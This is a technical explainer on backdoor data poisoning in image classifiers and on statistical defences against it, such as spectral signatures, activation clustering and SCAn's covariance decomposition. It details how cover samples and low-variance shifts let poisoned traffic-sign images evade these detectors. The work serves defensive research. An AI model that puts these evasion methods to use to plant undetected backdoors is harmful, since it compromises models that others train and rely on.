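# Detecting poisoned classes with statistical decomposition and higher-order feature statistics

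## Backdoor poisoning and the feature vectors it produces

Backdoor poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters a small share of the training examples so that the trained model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The planted behaviour is called the backdoor, and the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs is the target class. The risk arises whenever people train models on data they did not collect themselves.

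Road signs have been the standard example of backdoor poisoning since Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, superimposed a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on photographs of stop signs, labelled them as speed limits and trained a sign detector on a mixture of these and clean images. The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data, so testing it on clean images would have revealed little. It also classified a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed limit, with 95% confidence.

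Suppose a classifier is trained on GTSRB, a traffic-sign collection with 43 classes and 39,209 training images, and an outside contributor has added images of stop signs with stickers on them to a speed-limit class. The stickered images are the poisoned samples, and the speed-limit class is the poisoned class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines two rates that describe such an attack. The poisoning rate is the planted share of the whole training set, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. A low poisoning rate can hide a heavily poisoned class. Four hundred planted images are about 1% of GTSRB, but an average class has only about 900 images, so they would make up roughly 30% of the class they were added to.

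### Three kinds of trigger

A source-agnostic trigger works on inputs from any class, so the sticker makes the network classify a stop sign, a yield sign or a no-entry sign as a speed limit sign. A trigger can become nearly source-agnostic even when the attacker doesn't intend it. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added 200 triggered images to GTSRB, all from a single class, and the network then classified 54.6% of images from across all classes as the target when they carried the trigger. With 2,000 images from ten classes, the figure was 95.8%. Even random pictures belonging to no class were classified as the target at least 98.7% of the time when they carried the trigger. The network had learned to respond to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the image.

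A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from one or a few chosen source classes. Tang and colleagues make one by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label, such as a yield sign with the sticker that is still labelled as a yield sign. The network then has to learn to respond to the sticker only when it appears on a stop sign. With poisoned samples at 2% of the training data and cover samples at 0.1%, the model classified 97.0% of triggered source-class images and 12.1% of triggered images from other classes as the target class. Raising the cover samples to 1% cut the rate for other classes to 4.7%.

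A sample-specific, or dynamic, trigger differs from input to input. A generator computes a new pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image has little effect on another. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, ran such an attack on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. Triggers succeeded 99.7% of the time on the images they were computed for, while the model still classified 96.1% of images correctly when they carried a pattern computed for a different image. In this attack, the attacker trains the generator together with the victim model, which someone who only contributes data cannot do, so Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, class it as model manipulation. Other sample-specific triggers, hidden in the image by steganography, need only poisoned data.

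### Feature vectors and the two populations

A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers, one per layer, and its last layer computes the class from the list before it. An image's feature vector is the list at a chosen layer, often the next-to-last. Tang and colleagues write the model as $\text{Softmax}(L(R(x)))$, where $x$ is the image, $R(x)$ is its feature vector, $L$ is the last layer, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities.

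In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue that a poisoned class splits into two groups of feature vectors because the network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It identifies a clean speed-limit sign by the features of speed limits, but a stickered stop sign by the features of stop signs together with the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) add in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training tends to amplify whatever responds to the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label. On poisoned handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues separated clean from poisoned images with 58.6% accuracy by clustering the raw pixels and 99.97% accuracy by clustering the feature vectors. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their sign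 detectors that fired only when the trigger was present.

Still, the two populations are an assumption, which Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call latent separability in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that every defence must make some such assumption, because without one a trigger is just another feature of the data. For example, they pasted hats onto cat pictures in the training set without changing the labels, and could then push other images towards "cat" by adding a hat.

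The assumption can fail in both directions. A clean class may contain several populations, such as a "warning sign" class that includes signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and road dips. The poisoned images may also not form a separate group, especially in a clean-label attack, where the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plots the feature vectors from one such attack in two dimensions, and the clean and poisoned vectors overlap.

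### Measuring spread

Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two for simplicity. Four clean speed-limit images might have the feature vectors (6, 1), (6, 3), (14, 1) and (14, 3). Averaging each entry gives their **mean**, (10, 2).

The **covariance** matrix records how far the entries stray from the mean and whether they stray together. Its diagonal holds the variances, which are the average squared deviations, here 16 for the first entry and 1 for the second. The off-diagonal value is the average product of the two deviations, which is 0 here because the positive and negative products cancel. If the class held only (6, 1) and (14, 3), this value would be 4 because both entries rise together.

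Now add four stop signs at (16, 9), (16, 11), (24, 9) and (24, 11), with mean (20, 10). The **within-class covariance** describes the spread of images around their own class mean, averaged over the classes. The **between-class covariance** describes the spread of the class means themselves. The two means lie at (−5, −4) and (5, 4) from their midpoint, so

$$S_{\text{within}} = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{between}} = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

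Tang and colleagues write these as $S_\varepsilon$ and $S_\mu$, and their test, SCAn, assumes that the first is the same for every class.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a point lies from a mean in units of the spread in each direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T S^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

The points (14, 2) and (10, 6) both lie 4 units from the speed-limit mean in plain distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The first is an ordinary speed-limit sign, perhaps in poor light. The second lies in a direction where speed-limit signs hardly vary, and might be a stickered stop sign. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes a detector that uses this distance from clean data as its score, but warns that triggered inputs can overlap heavily with clean ones, so a general search for outliers is not enough. A few dozen images are also too few to reliably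 estimate the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis distance requires, which contains 131,328 separate numbers for a 512-entry feature vector.

Extreme values also distort variances, because squaring gives them so much weight. The **median absolute deviation (MAD)**, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median, avoids this. For the four speed-limit images, the MADs of the two entries are 4 and 1, the same as their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). If the last image changes from (14, 3) to (14, 300), the MAD of the second entry is still 1, but its standard deviation rises from 1 to about 129. Defenders also use MAD to compare classes, by giving each class a score and counting how many MADs that score lies from the median score. Ma and colleagues first multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation when the data follow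 a normal distribution.

### Two older tests

For each class, Tran and colleagues subtract the mean from every feature vector, find the direction along which the class spreads most (the top singular vector of the centred data), and score each sample by its squared projection onto that direction. They then delete the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the maximum number they assume the attacker planted, and retrain. The idea is that planted samples with a distant mean increase the class's spread in their direction. They prove that the direction separates the groups, with an error below $\varepsilon$ in each, if $\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the clean and planted means, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the planted share. At a share of 5%, this requires a large gap of about $11\sigma$, though the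 condition is sufficient rather than necessary. In their ResNet runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at most seven of 500 planted images remained after the deletion. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still describes the method in nearly the same form.

Chen and colleagues compress the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers by independent component analysis, then run 2-means, which divides the class into two clusters around two centres. 2-means splits every class, poisoned or not, so a further step has to judge the split. One option is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split 70/30 at worst, while most classes with 15% poison split 85/15. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other; they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. They found it best to retrain without one cluster and check whether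 the new model gives the removed images their original label. The method needs no trusted images, but the poisoned group can't be too small. Lin and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits with poisoned samples taken from small classes and relabelled as the largest. It caught 61.8% of them when the largest class was twice the size of the small ones, and 0.1% when it was 200 times the size.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies both approaches as training-data sanitization and notes that such methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data. An attacker who plants fewer images is harder to detect but risks the backdoor not working.

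### Class verdicts, sample removal and the defender's position

A defender must decide whether the speed-limit class is poisoned and, if so, which of its images to delete. The extra step in Chen and colleagues' method addresses the first decision. Tran and colleagues skip that decision and delete images from every class. If the defender allows for 5% poison, their method deletes 7.5% of the images in each clean class.

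The error rates for the two decisions are measured over different units, classes and samples. If one class in GTSRB is poisoned, wrongly flagging one of the other 42 gives a class-level false positive rate of 2.4%. A sample-level false positive rate of 2% would mean discarding nearly 800 clean images.

Flagging poisoned classes before removing samples can greatly reduce the number of clean samples removed. Yang and colleagues flag a class when its score lies more than ten MADs above the median class, and remove samples only from flagged classes. When they skipped the flagging step and scored samples in every class, the true positive rate on samples barely changed, but the false positive rate rose from under 2% to between 47% and 63%, depending on the dataset. Their method fits its suspicious direction to the same samples it inspects, so in a clean class it can fit accidental structure. However,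 if a poisoned class isn't flagged, all its planted images remain. Beatrix, the test of Ma and colleagues, scores single inputs first and then uses the results to judge the class.

All of these methods give the defender access to the training data and the trained model, including its internal activations. Most of the newer ones also require a clean reference set, a small set of samples the defender trusts to be free of poison. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or whether any poison is present. Other assumptions vary. Tang and colleagues assume the defender has no control over how the model is trained and holds clean data amounting to between 1% and 10% of the training set. Yang and colleagues let the defender choose the architecture and the training method, and use 30 clean images per class by default. Ma and colleagues also use 30 per class, though their first aim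 is to check inputs to a deployed model.

For GTSRB, 30 reference images per class comes to 1,290 images, about 3% of the training set. Checking that these images are clean is harder than collecting them. Ma and colleagues point out that some triggers are invisible, so a person looking through the images can easily pass a poisoned one as clean. The source of the images is therefore better evidence that they are clean than their appearance.

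## Why one direction or two clusters can miss source-specific triggers

In their source-specific attack, TaCT (targeted contamination attack), Tang and colleagues combine poisoned samples from a source class with cover samples from other classes. They argue that the cover samples bring the feature vectors of poisoned and clean images so close together that tests within a single class no longer find two groups. This would affect both the spectral test of Tran and colleagues and the clustering test of Chen and colleagues.

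### What cover samples do to the features

Without cover samples, a trigger tends to become source-agnostic, especially when the planted images come from many classes. But the GTSRB run with ten source classes also had ten times as many planted images as the run with one. Tang and colleagues therefore also increased the number of images while keeping to one source class. The table gives the share of triggered images from all classes that the network classified as the target:

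| Planted images | All from one source class | 200 from each of several source classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | – |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (two classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (three classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (five classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (ten classes) |

Planting ten times as many images added 12.5 percentage points when they all came from the same class and 41.2 when they came from ten classes. A likely reason is that images from one class share their content, so the network can partly associate the target label with that content. Planted images from ten classes have only the trigger in common.

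Cover samples have the opposite effect, even in small numbers. Judging from the table, with poisoned samples at 2% of the training data, roughly 60% of triggered images would probably be classified as the target class without them. Adding about 40 cover samples (0.1% of the data) lowered the rate for images outside the source class to 12.1%, while the backdoor still worked on the source class and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 96%.

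In the earlier example of stop signs with stickers, if every stickered training image has the label "speed limit", the model can fit them all by responding strongly to the sticker. The response must be strong enough to outweigh the rest of the image. If the training set also contains stickered yield signs with the label "yield", the same response causes errors on them. Training then favours a response that depends on the sticker and the stop sign together. The feature vector of a stickered stop sign keeps more of its stop-sign content, and the sticker only has to move it far enough to change the predicted class.

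This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is a pair of plots. Tang and colleagues projected the target class onto its first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions in which it spreads most. Clean and poisoned images formed separate groups when the attack used no cover samples and overlapped when it did, but they could still be separated in a direction the plots don't show. Neural Cleanse provides better evidence that the trigger no longer works alone. This defence searches for a small pattern that makes a model assign any image to a given class, and it flagged the target class in only 89 of 1,376 models with a TaCT backdoor.

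### A shift in a direction with little spread

A small example shows how two groups can be easy to separate and still escape both tests. Suppose a class has 1,000 images and each feature vector has two entries. The first entry follows brightness and has a variance of 25 among clean images. The second has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the first. Fifty of the images are poisoned, and they differ from the others only by a shift of 4 along the second entry. The variance of that entry in the whole class is then

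$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 4^2 = 1.76.$$

The variance of the first entry is still 25, so the top direction is still brightness. The spectral test therefore scores images by how unusually bright or dark they are, and the poisoned images don't differ from the rest in brightness. If the defender deletes the 75 highest-scoring images (1.5 times the number planted), about four of them will be poisoned, the same as in a random deletion. Poisoning more of the class would not reveal the shift either, because the variance of the second entry would reach only 5 even if half the class were poisoned. At a 5% share, the shift would have to exceed 22.5 to replace brightness as the top direction.

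Clustering has the same problem. 2-means searches for the split that most reduces the squared distances between images and their cluster centres. If brightness follows a normal distribution, splitting bright images from dark ones reduces the average squared distance by about 15.9, compared with 0.76 for splitting poisoned images from clean ones. The algorithm therefore returns two clusters of about equal size, much as it would for a clean class. Chen and colleagues first apply independent component analysis, which usually gives the components equal spread. But even with both variances scaled to 1, the brightness split reduces the average squared distance more, by 0.64 compared with 0.43.

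Dividing each entry by its standard deviation among *clean* images, here 5 and 1, fixes this. The variances in the class become 1 and 1.76, and the top direction is the one that separates the groups. If both groups are normally distributed, deleting the 75 highest-scoring images now removes about 47 of the 50 poisoned images and 28 clean ones. For longer feature vectors, the same operation is called whitening. It replaces each vector $h$ with $S^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$, where $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the clean images. Distances after whitening are Mahalanobis distances.

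Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would make both variances exactly 1, so neither direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a general construction of both failures. If the clean variance in other directions is large enough, the top direction becomes almost perpendicular to the poison. The poisoned samples then project close to the centre of the class, so deleting the samples with the most extreme projections can only raise the poisoned share. After whitening with a covariance that includes the poison, the top direction is effectively random.

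The clean covariance is hard to learn from a class that may be poisoned. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) use robust estimators, which limit how far a minority of bad samples can distort the result. On CIFAR-10 they found that the direction separating clean from poisoned images commonly had low variance, and that the plain spectral test failed against most of the attacks they tried. In one example, 125 poisoned images overlapped with 5,000 clean ones along the top direction before whitening and separated from them afterwards. In another, the trigger was a single coloured pixel. When the attacker planted between 64 and 256 images, the plain test deleted clean images instead of poisoned ones, and the retrained model was more vulnerable than one without any defence. These attacks used no cover samples, so a source-agnostic trigger can also evade the plain test.

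Robust whitening is hard with the amount of data a class usually contains. The theory requires a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of entries per image, and here each class had about 5,000 images with 4,096 entries each. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the top $k$ directions before estimating the covariance. If $k$ is too small, they may discard the direction that separates the groups. If it is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable, and even 60 directions could make the method fail completely. They choose $k$ with a separate algorithm.

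Even after whitening, they found that the top direction alone was not always enough. When 500 images carried the one-pixel trigger, scoring by that direction left 118 of them in the data, while their own score left none. Their score uses all the remaining directions but gives exponentially more weight to those whose variance is still above normal. In the two-entry example, its default setting would give the second entry about 55 times the weight of the first.

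### How the two tests perform on TaCT

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 models on GTSRB to test clustering, covering all 43 target classes with 32 combinations of trigger and position. Each training set contained 800 poisoned images from one source class and 400 cover samples from two other classes. They followed the method of Chen and colleagues and judged each class by its silhouette score. Target-class scores overlapped with those of clean classes, and a defender would have had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

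A silhouette score can miss a poisoned class even when its poisoned and clean feature vectors form separate clusters, so a missed detection doesn't prove that they overlap. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks whose poisoned and clean activations separated well enough for clustering to clean the training set, provided the defender already knew the target class. The silhouette test still missed more than half of these attacks. The detection threshold also leaves little room for error. On handwritten digits, clean models scored up to 0.11, while catching 75% of attacks required a threshold of 0.15 or lower.

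The spectral test of Tran and colleagues ranks samples by their scores along one direction. Tang and colleagues wrongly describe it as a special version of clustering that uses the first two principal components. They conclude that it must fail as well, but leave out the result for lack of space. Because the test doesn't cluster samples, a failure of 2-means doesn't settle how it would do. The closest evidence they print is an appendix plot for a model with a TaCT backdoor, where principal components analysis and two other standard outlier detectors all gave many false positives.

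There is also evidence that clean and poisoned images remain separate. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran TaCT on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned and 150 cover samples. After training with ordinary data augmentation (random flips and crops), a plot of the target class showed a notable gap between the two groups. They also computed a silhouette score using the true clean and poisoned labels, which a defender would not have. The score was 0.29 for TaCT and 0.47 for a plain patch trigger, so the cover samples appear to reduce the separation but not eliminate it.

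The two sets of plots differ in the dataset, the network, the number of planted images and the way features are reduced to two dimensions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of augmentation. Tang and colleagues kept the two directions of greatest spread, while Qi and colleagues used t-SNE, which is designed to place each point near its closest neighbours. A gap in a low-variance direction could be clear in the t-SNE plots but invisible in the others. A result from SPECTRE, which whitens the features, is consistent with this. When Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it found 91.8% of the TaCT samples, given the target class and the number of poisoned samples.

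If a defender controls training, it makes sense to train one model with augmentation and one without, and run the test on features from both. Qi and colleagues found that augmentation can change a defence's results significantly, and there is no way to know beforehand which model will work better.

### When both tests fail on an ordinary trigger

A more recent failure looks similar but has a different cause. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines the two older tests into one score for use in medical imaging. The paper evaluates them on PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays, and on CIFAR-10, using a white 3×3 patch in the corner of the image as the trigger. The poisoned samples came from any class other than the target, and there were no cover samples, so the trigger was source-agnostic and the experiments did not test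 detection of TaCT.

The table orders them by the poisoned share of the target class. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Best possible spectral AUROC | Poisoned images caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
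| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.0% |

The values in the "best possible" column are below 1 because Tamang replaces each spectral score with its rank inside the class, so the most unusual images of a clean class rank as high as those of the poisoned class. Even a test that put every poisoned image at the top of its class could not reach an AUROC of 1. On the X-rays, the spectral test therefore stayed close to the best possible value throughout, although its AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.894.

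On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, both tests failed, while the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs, probably because it flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. This limit is meant to prevent false alarms in clean classes, but half of this target class was poisoned. Tamang did not check whether the clusters matched the clean and poisoned groups. The combined score could not help, because it ranks images exactly as the spectral test does when clustering flags nothing.

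Tamang doesn't explain the spectral failure, but it may result from how the score is calculated. The score is a squared distance from the class mean. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the two groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the poisoned group is centred $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the class mean and the clean group $\varepsilon\Delta$. At a share of 5%, those distances are $0.95\Delta$ and $0.05\Delta$. At 50%, both are $0.5\Delta$, so the groups differ only in which side of the mean they are on, and squaring removes that difference. The scores would then be nearly useless even if the test had found exactly the right direction. The proof by Tran and colleagues assumes a poisoned share below one half.

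The same limit matters for the TaCT experiments on GTSRB. An average GTSRB class has about 900 images, so 800 poisoned ones would make up almost half of the target class. If the spectral test failed on those models, the size of the poisoned group could have been the reason, regardless of how the cover samples affected the features.

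## Estimating identity and variation from clean data

Tang and colleagues estimate the clean covariance from all classes in a clean reference set, rather than from a class that may contain poison. Their test, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), assumes that images vary in the same way within every class. If this holds, the covariance estimated from the clean images should also describe the clean part of a poisoned class.

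### The two-component model

SCAn treats the feature vector of an image in class $t$ as a sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu_t \sim N(0, S_\mu), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, S_\varepsilon).$$

The identity vector $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in the class, and the variation $\varepsilon$ differs from image to image. For a speed-limit sign, the identity might reflect the red ring and the digits, and the variation might reflect lighting, camera angle and blur. As before, $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$ are the between-class and within-class covariances. Both parts have a mean of zero, so the defender first subtracts the average of all feature vectors.

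Tang and colleagues state two assumptions:

- **Two-component decomposition:** every feature vector is the sum of an identity and a variation that are independent of each other.
- **Universal variation:** the variation has the same distribution in every uninfected class and among the clean images of the attacked class.

The formulas also require the distributions to be normal, which isn't guaranteed by classes sharing the same distribution. In a poisoned class, the planted images have their own identity vector. SCAn's likelihood-ratio test compares a model with one identity against a model with two.

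### Origin in face recognition

*A Unified Framework for Subspace Face Recognition* (Wang and Tang, 2004) divides the difference between two photographs of faces into an intrinsic difference between the people, a transformation difference caused by factors such as expression and lighting, and noise. Two photographs of the same person differ only by transformation and noise. Tang and colleagues cite this work and assume that a well-trained network largely removes the noise, which leaves identity and variation. However, Wang and Tang worked with differences between pairs of pixel images, so their results don't show that a neural network's feature vectors divide in the same way.

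The equations come from *Bayesian Face Revisited* (2012), by Chen, Cao and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed activation clustering. Their task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Earlier Bayesian methods used only the difference between the two photographs' feature vectors, which discards information about where the vectors lie. *Bayesian Face Revisited* models both vectors together, and the covariance between the vectors is $S_\mu$ if the photographs show the same person and zero if they don't. The method reached 92.4% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of celebrity photographs. Its inputs were descriptors of local image texture, so this result also doesn't test the model on features from a network trained to classify.

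### The estimation procedure

The defender sees only $r$, not $\mu$ or $\varepsilon$. The average of a class's feature vectors approximates its identity well but still contains some variation. Suppose feature vectors have a single entry, with $S_\mu = 4$, $S_\varepsilon = 1$ and five images per class. The class averages then have a variance of $4 + 1/5 = 4.2$, slightly more than the variance of the identities.

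Expectation-maximization (EM) is a general method for fitting models with hidden quantities. It alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and updating the model's parameters. For SCAn, it works as follows:

1. Run the clean images through the model under test, collect their feature vectors and subtract the overall average.
2. Choose starting values for $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$, such as the covariance of the class averages and the covariance of images around those averages.
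3. Estimate the identity of each class from the current matrices, and subtract it from each image's feature vector to get the variation. This is the E-step.
4. Replace $S_\mu$ with the covariance of the estimated identities, and $S_\varepsilon$ with the covariance of the estimated variations. This is the M-step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the matrices stop changing.

The defender then uses the two matrices to estimate an identity for each class of the full training set, which may contain poison.

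The defender must run the clean images through the model being tested, because the covariance differs between models. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on GTSRB with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. The distances between their $S_\varepsilon$ matrices were about as large as the matrices themselves, so a defender can't reuse a matrix from an earlier training run.

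Chen, Cao and colleagues found that the starting values had little effect. They trained on nearly 100,000 photographs of 2,995 people and tried four combinations of random and data-based starting matrices. Accuracy was between 89.3% and 89.4% each time. The data-based matrices without EM reached 87.8%, so EM improved accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

### How the identity estimate shrinks the class mean

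For a class with $m$ images, the E-step stacks their feature vectors into one long vector. Two images of the same class share their identity but not their variation, so the covariance of the stacked vector has $S_\mu + S_\varepsilon$ in each diagonal block and $S_\mu$ everywhere else. Its inverse has the same pattern, with $F + G$ in the diagonal blocks and $G$ elsewhere. Multiplying the two matrices and setting the result equal to the identity matrix gives

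$$F = S_\varepsilon^{-1}, \qquad G = -(mS_\mu + S_\varepsilon)^{-1} S_\mu S_\varepsilon^{-1}.$$

The standard formula for the expected value of one normal variable given another then gives the estimated identity:

$$\hat\mu = S_\mu (F + mG) \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i.$$

The middle factor simplifies:

$$F + mG = (mS_\mu + S_\varepsilon)^{-1}\big[(mS_\mu + S_\varepsilon) - mS_\mu\big] S_\varepsilon^{-1} = (mS_\mu + S_\varepsilon)^{-1}.$$

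The sum of the feature vectors is $m$ times their mean $\bar r$, so

$$\hat\mu = m S_\mu (m S_\mu + S_\varepsilon)^{-1}\, \bar r.$$

This estimate is the class mean shrunk towards zero, which here is the average of all classes. In the one-entry example, the estimate multiplies the class mean by $5 \times 4 / (5 \times 4 + 1) = 20/21$, or about 0.95, so a class whose mean is 10 units above the overall average has an estimated identity of about 9.52. This factor is the share of the class mean's variance that comes from identity, $4/4.2$. The rest comes from the variation that remains after averaging five images.

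With one image instead of five, the factor falls to 0.8. With 900 images, about the size of an average GTSRB class, it is 0.9997, so shrinkage hardly matters when the defender applies the formula to the full training set. Entries that differ little between classes shrink more. If $S_\mu$ were 0.1 instead of 4, the factor for five images would be one third.

Using $F$ and $G$ also means inverting only 512 × 512 matrices. With $m = 30$ images and $d = 512$ entries per feature vector, the stacked vector has 15,360 entries, and inverting its covariance directly would take time proportional to $m^3d^3$.

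The *Supplemental material for "Bayesian Face Revisited"*, which accompanies the original face-recognition work, mistakenly has $m + 1$ in place of $m$ in its formula for $G$, because the derivation counts $m$ other images in the class when there are only $m - 1$. In the one-entry example, this error would change the factor from 0.95 to 0.80. Tang and colleagues give the correct formula.

### The uncertainty that the update leaves out

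The M-step in both papers uses only the covariance of the estimates. Exact EM adds the remaining uncertainty in each estimate. Without this term, the update moves away from the correct values even if it starts at them.

In the one-entry example, the estimated identities have a variance of $(20/21)^2 \times 4.2 = 80/21$, or about 3.81. The remaining uncertainty about each identity has a variance of $4/21$, and adding it gives exactly 4. The estimated variations have a variance of about 0.81, and adding the same $4/21$ gives 1. Without this correction, and with many classes, repeated updates settle at about 3.87 for $S_\mu$ and 0.81 for $S_\varepsilon$, so the within-class variance is about 19% too low. This error is roughly $1/m$, or about 3% with 30 images per class. If the error is similar in every direction, it should have little effect on SCAn, which compares each class's score with those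 of the other classes.

A more serious problem arises in directions where classes differ little. If $S_\mu$ starts at less than about a nineteenth of $S_\varepsilon$ in this example, each update reduces it further until it reaches zero. This happens from any starting value if the true $S_\mu$ is below about 0.57 times $S_\varepsilon$ with five images per class, or about 0.10 times with 30. Once $S_\mu$ is zero in some direction, every identity estimate is zero there too, so SCAn can't use a difference between clean and poisoned images in that direction.

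Cao, Wipf and colleagues (2013) describe the same shortcut in *Supplementary Materials for "A Practical Transfer Learning Algorithm for Face Verification"*. They leave out the uncertainty because it tends to be very small and accuracy was essentially unchanged without it. However, their analysis shows that when the M-step has no regularization, as in SCAn, the shortcut can reach degenerate solutions from bad starting values, while the exact version avoids them. Liang, Ding and Xue (2015) report in *Advanced Joint Bayesian Method for Face Verification* that the method of Chen, Cao and colleagues loses accuracy because it makes too little use of EM, and that their own version verifies faces more accurately.

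These disagreements concern face verification, and Tang and colleagues do not compare the two updates for backdoor detection. The exact version takes little more computation, so a defender with only a few clean images per class has good reason to use it.

### How much clean data the covariance needs

The networks that Tang and colleagues used for GTSRB and CIFAR-10 have 512 entries in their next-to-last layer. The number of clean images limits how many of these 512 directions the defender can measure. With 300 images, 30 in each of ten classes, the deviations from the class means span at most 290 directions. At least 222 directions then have an estimated variance of zero. This makes the estimated covariance matrix singular, so it has no inverse, which SCAn needs to calculate Mahalanobis distances.

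Having slightly more images than entries isn't enough either. Suppose the data are normally distributed with a true variance of 1 in every direction. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the sample covariance of random data, then gives the approximate range of the estimated variances. The table applies when the sample includes every class and the defender measures deviations from the class means.

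| Clean images | Directions with zero estimated variance | Lowest and highest estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 118 (0.3% of GTSRB) | 437 | 0 and 13.1 |
| 300 (30 per class of CIFAR-10) | 222 | 0 and 5.4 |
| 392 (1% of GTSRB) | 163 | 0 and 4.9 |
| 1,000 from GTSRB | 0 | 0.07 and 3.0 |
| 3,921 (10% of GTSRB) | 0 | 0.41 and 1.9 |

With 1,000 images, the matrix can be inverted, but a direction with an estimated variance of 0.07 counts about 14 times as much as it should in a squared Mahalanobis distance. Wang and Tang saw the effect of such errors in face recognition. When they divided each direction by its spread, accuracy peaked at 84.3% with about 150 directions and fell as they added more, because the later directions contained more noise than information about the face.

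One remedy is to regularize the matrix, for example by adding a small constant to every variance. The constant affects how heavily shifts in low-variance directions count. If it is 0.1, a shift in a direction with zero estimated variance has a weight of 10, compared with about 0.9 in a direction whose estimated variance is 1. Cao and colleagues instead blend each estimate with a covariance from an earlier, larger dataset. For SCAn, that covariance would have to describe the same network's features. A pseudo-inverse also makes the calculation possible, but it gives zero weight to directions with no measured variance and so hides any poison in them.

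The other remedy is to reduce the number of entries before estimating the covariance. Chen, Cao and colleagues kept 2,000 directions for their nearly 100,000 photographs. A defender with 300 images would need to keep far fewer, perhaps 50. With 50, the estimates in the same calculation would range from 0.34 to 2.0. As with SPECTRE, this risks discarding the direction that separates clean from poisoned images.

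The between-class covariance is harder to estimate because each class has only one identity. Chen, Cao and colleagues therefore recommend training data that are both "wide" and "deep", with many people and many photographs of each. CIFAR-10 is deep but not wide. Its ten classes determine at most nine directions of $S_\mu$, regardless of the number of images, and without regularization all the identity estimates lie within those directions. SCAn may still detect a source-specific attack, because the planted images probably keep some features of their source class, and the direction from the target class to the source class is one of the nine. A shift caused only by the trigger could lie mostly outside these directions.

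MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset, has 647,608 classes with about six images each, so a 10% sample contains fewer than one image per class on average. One clean image of a class isn't enough to tell which part of its feature vector is identity and which is variation.

### Tests with less clean data and contaminated clean data

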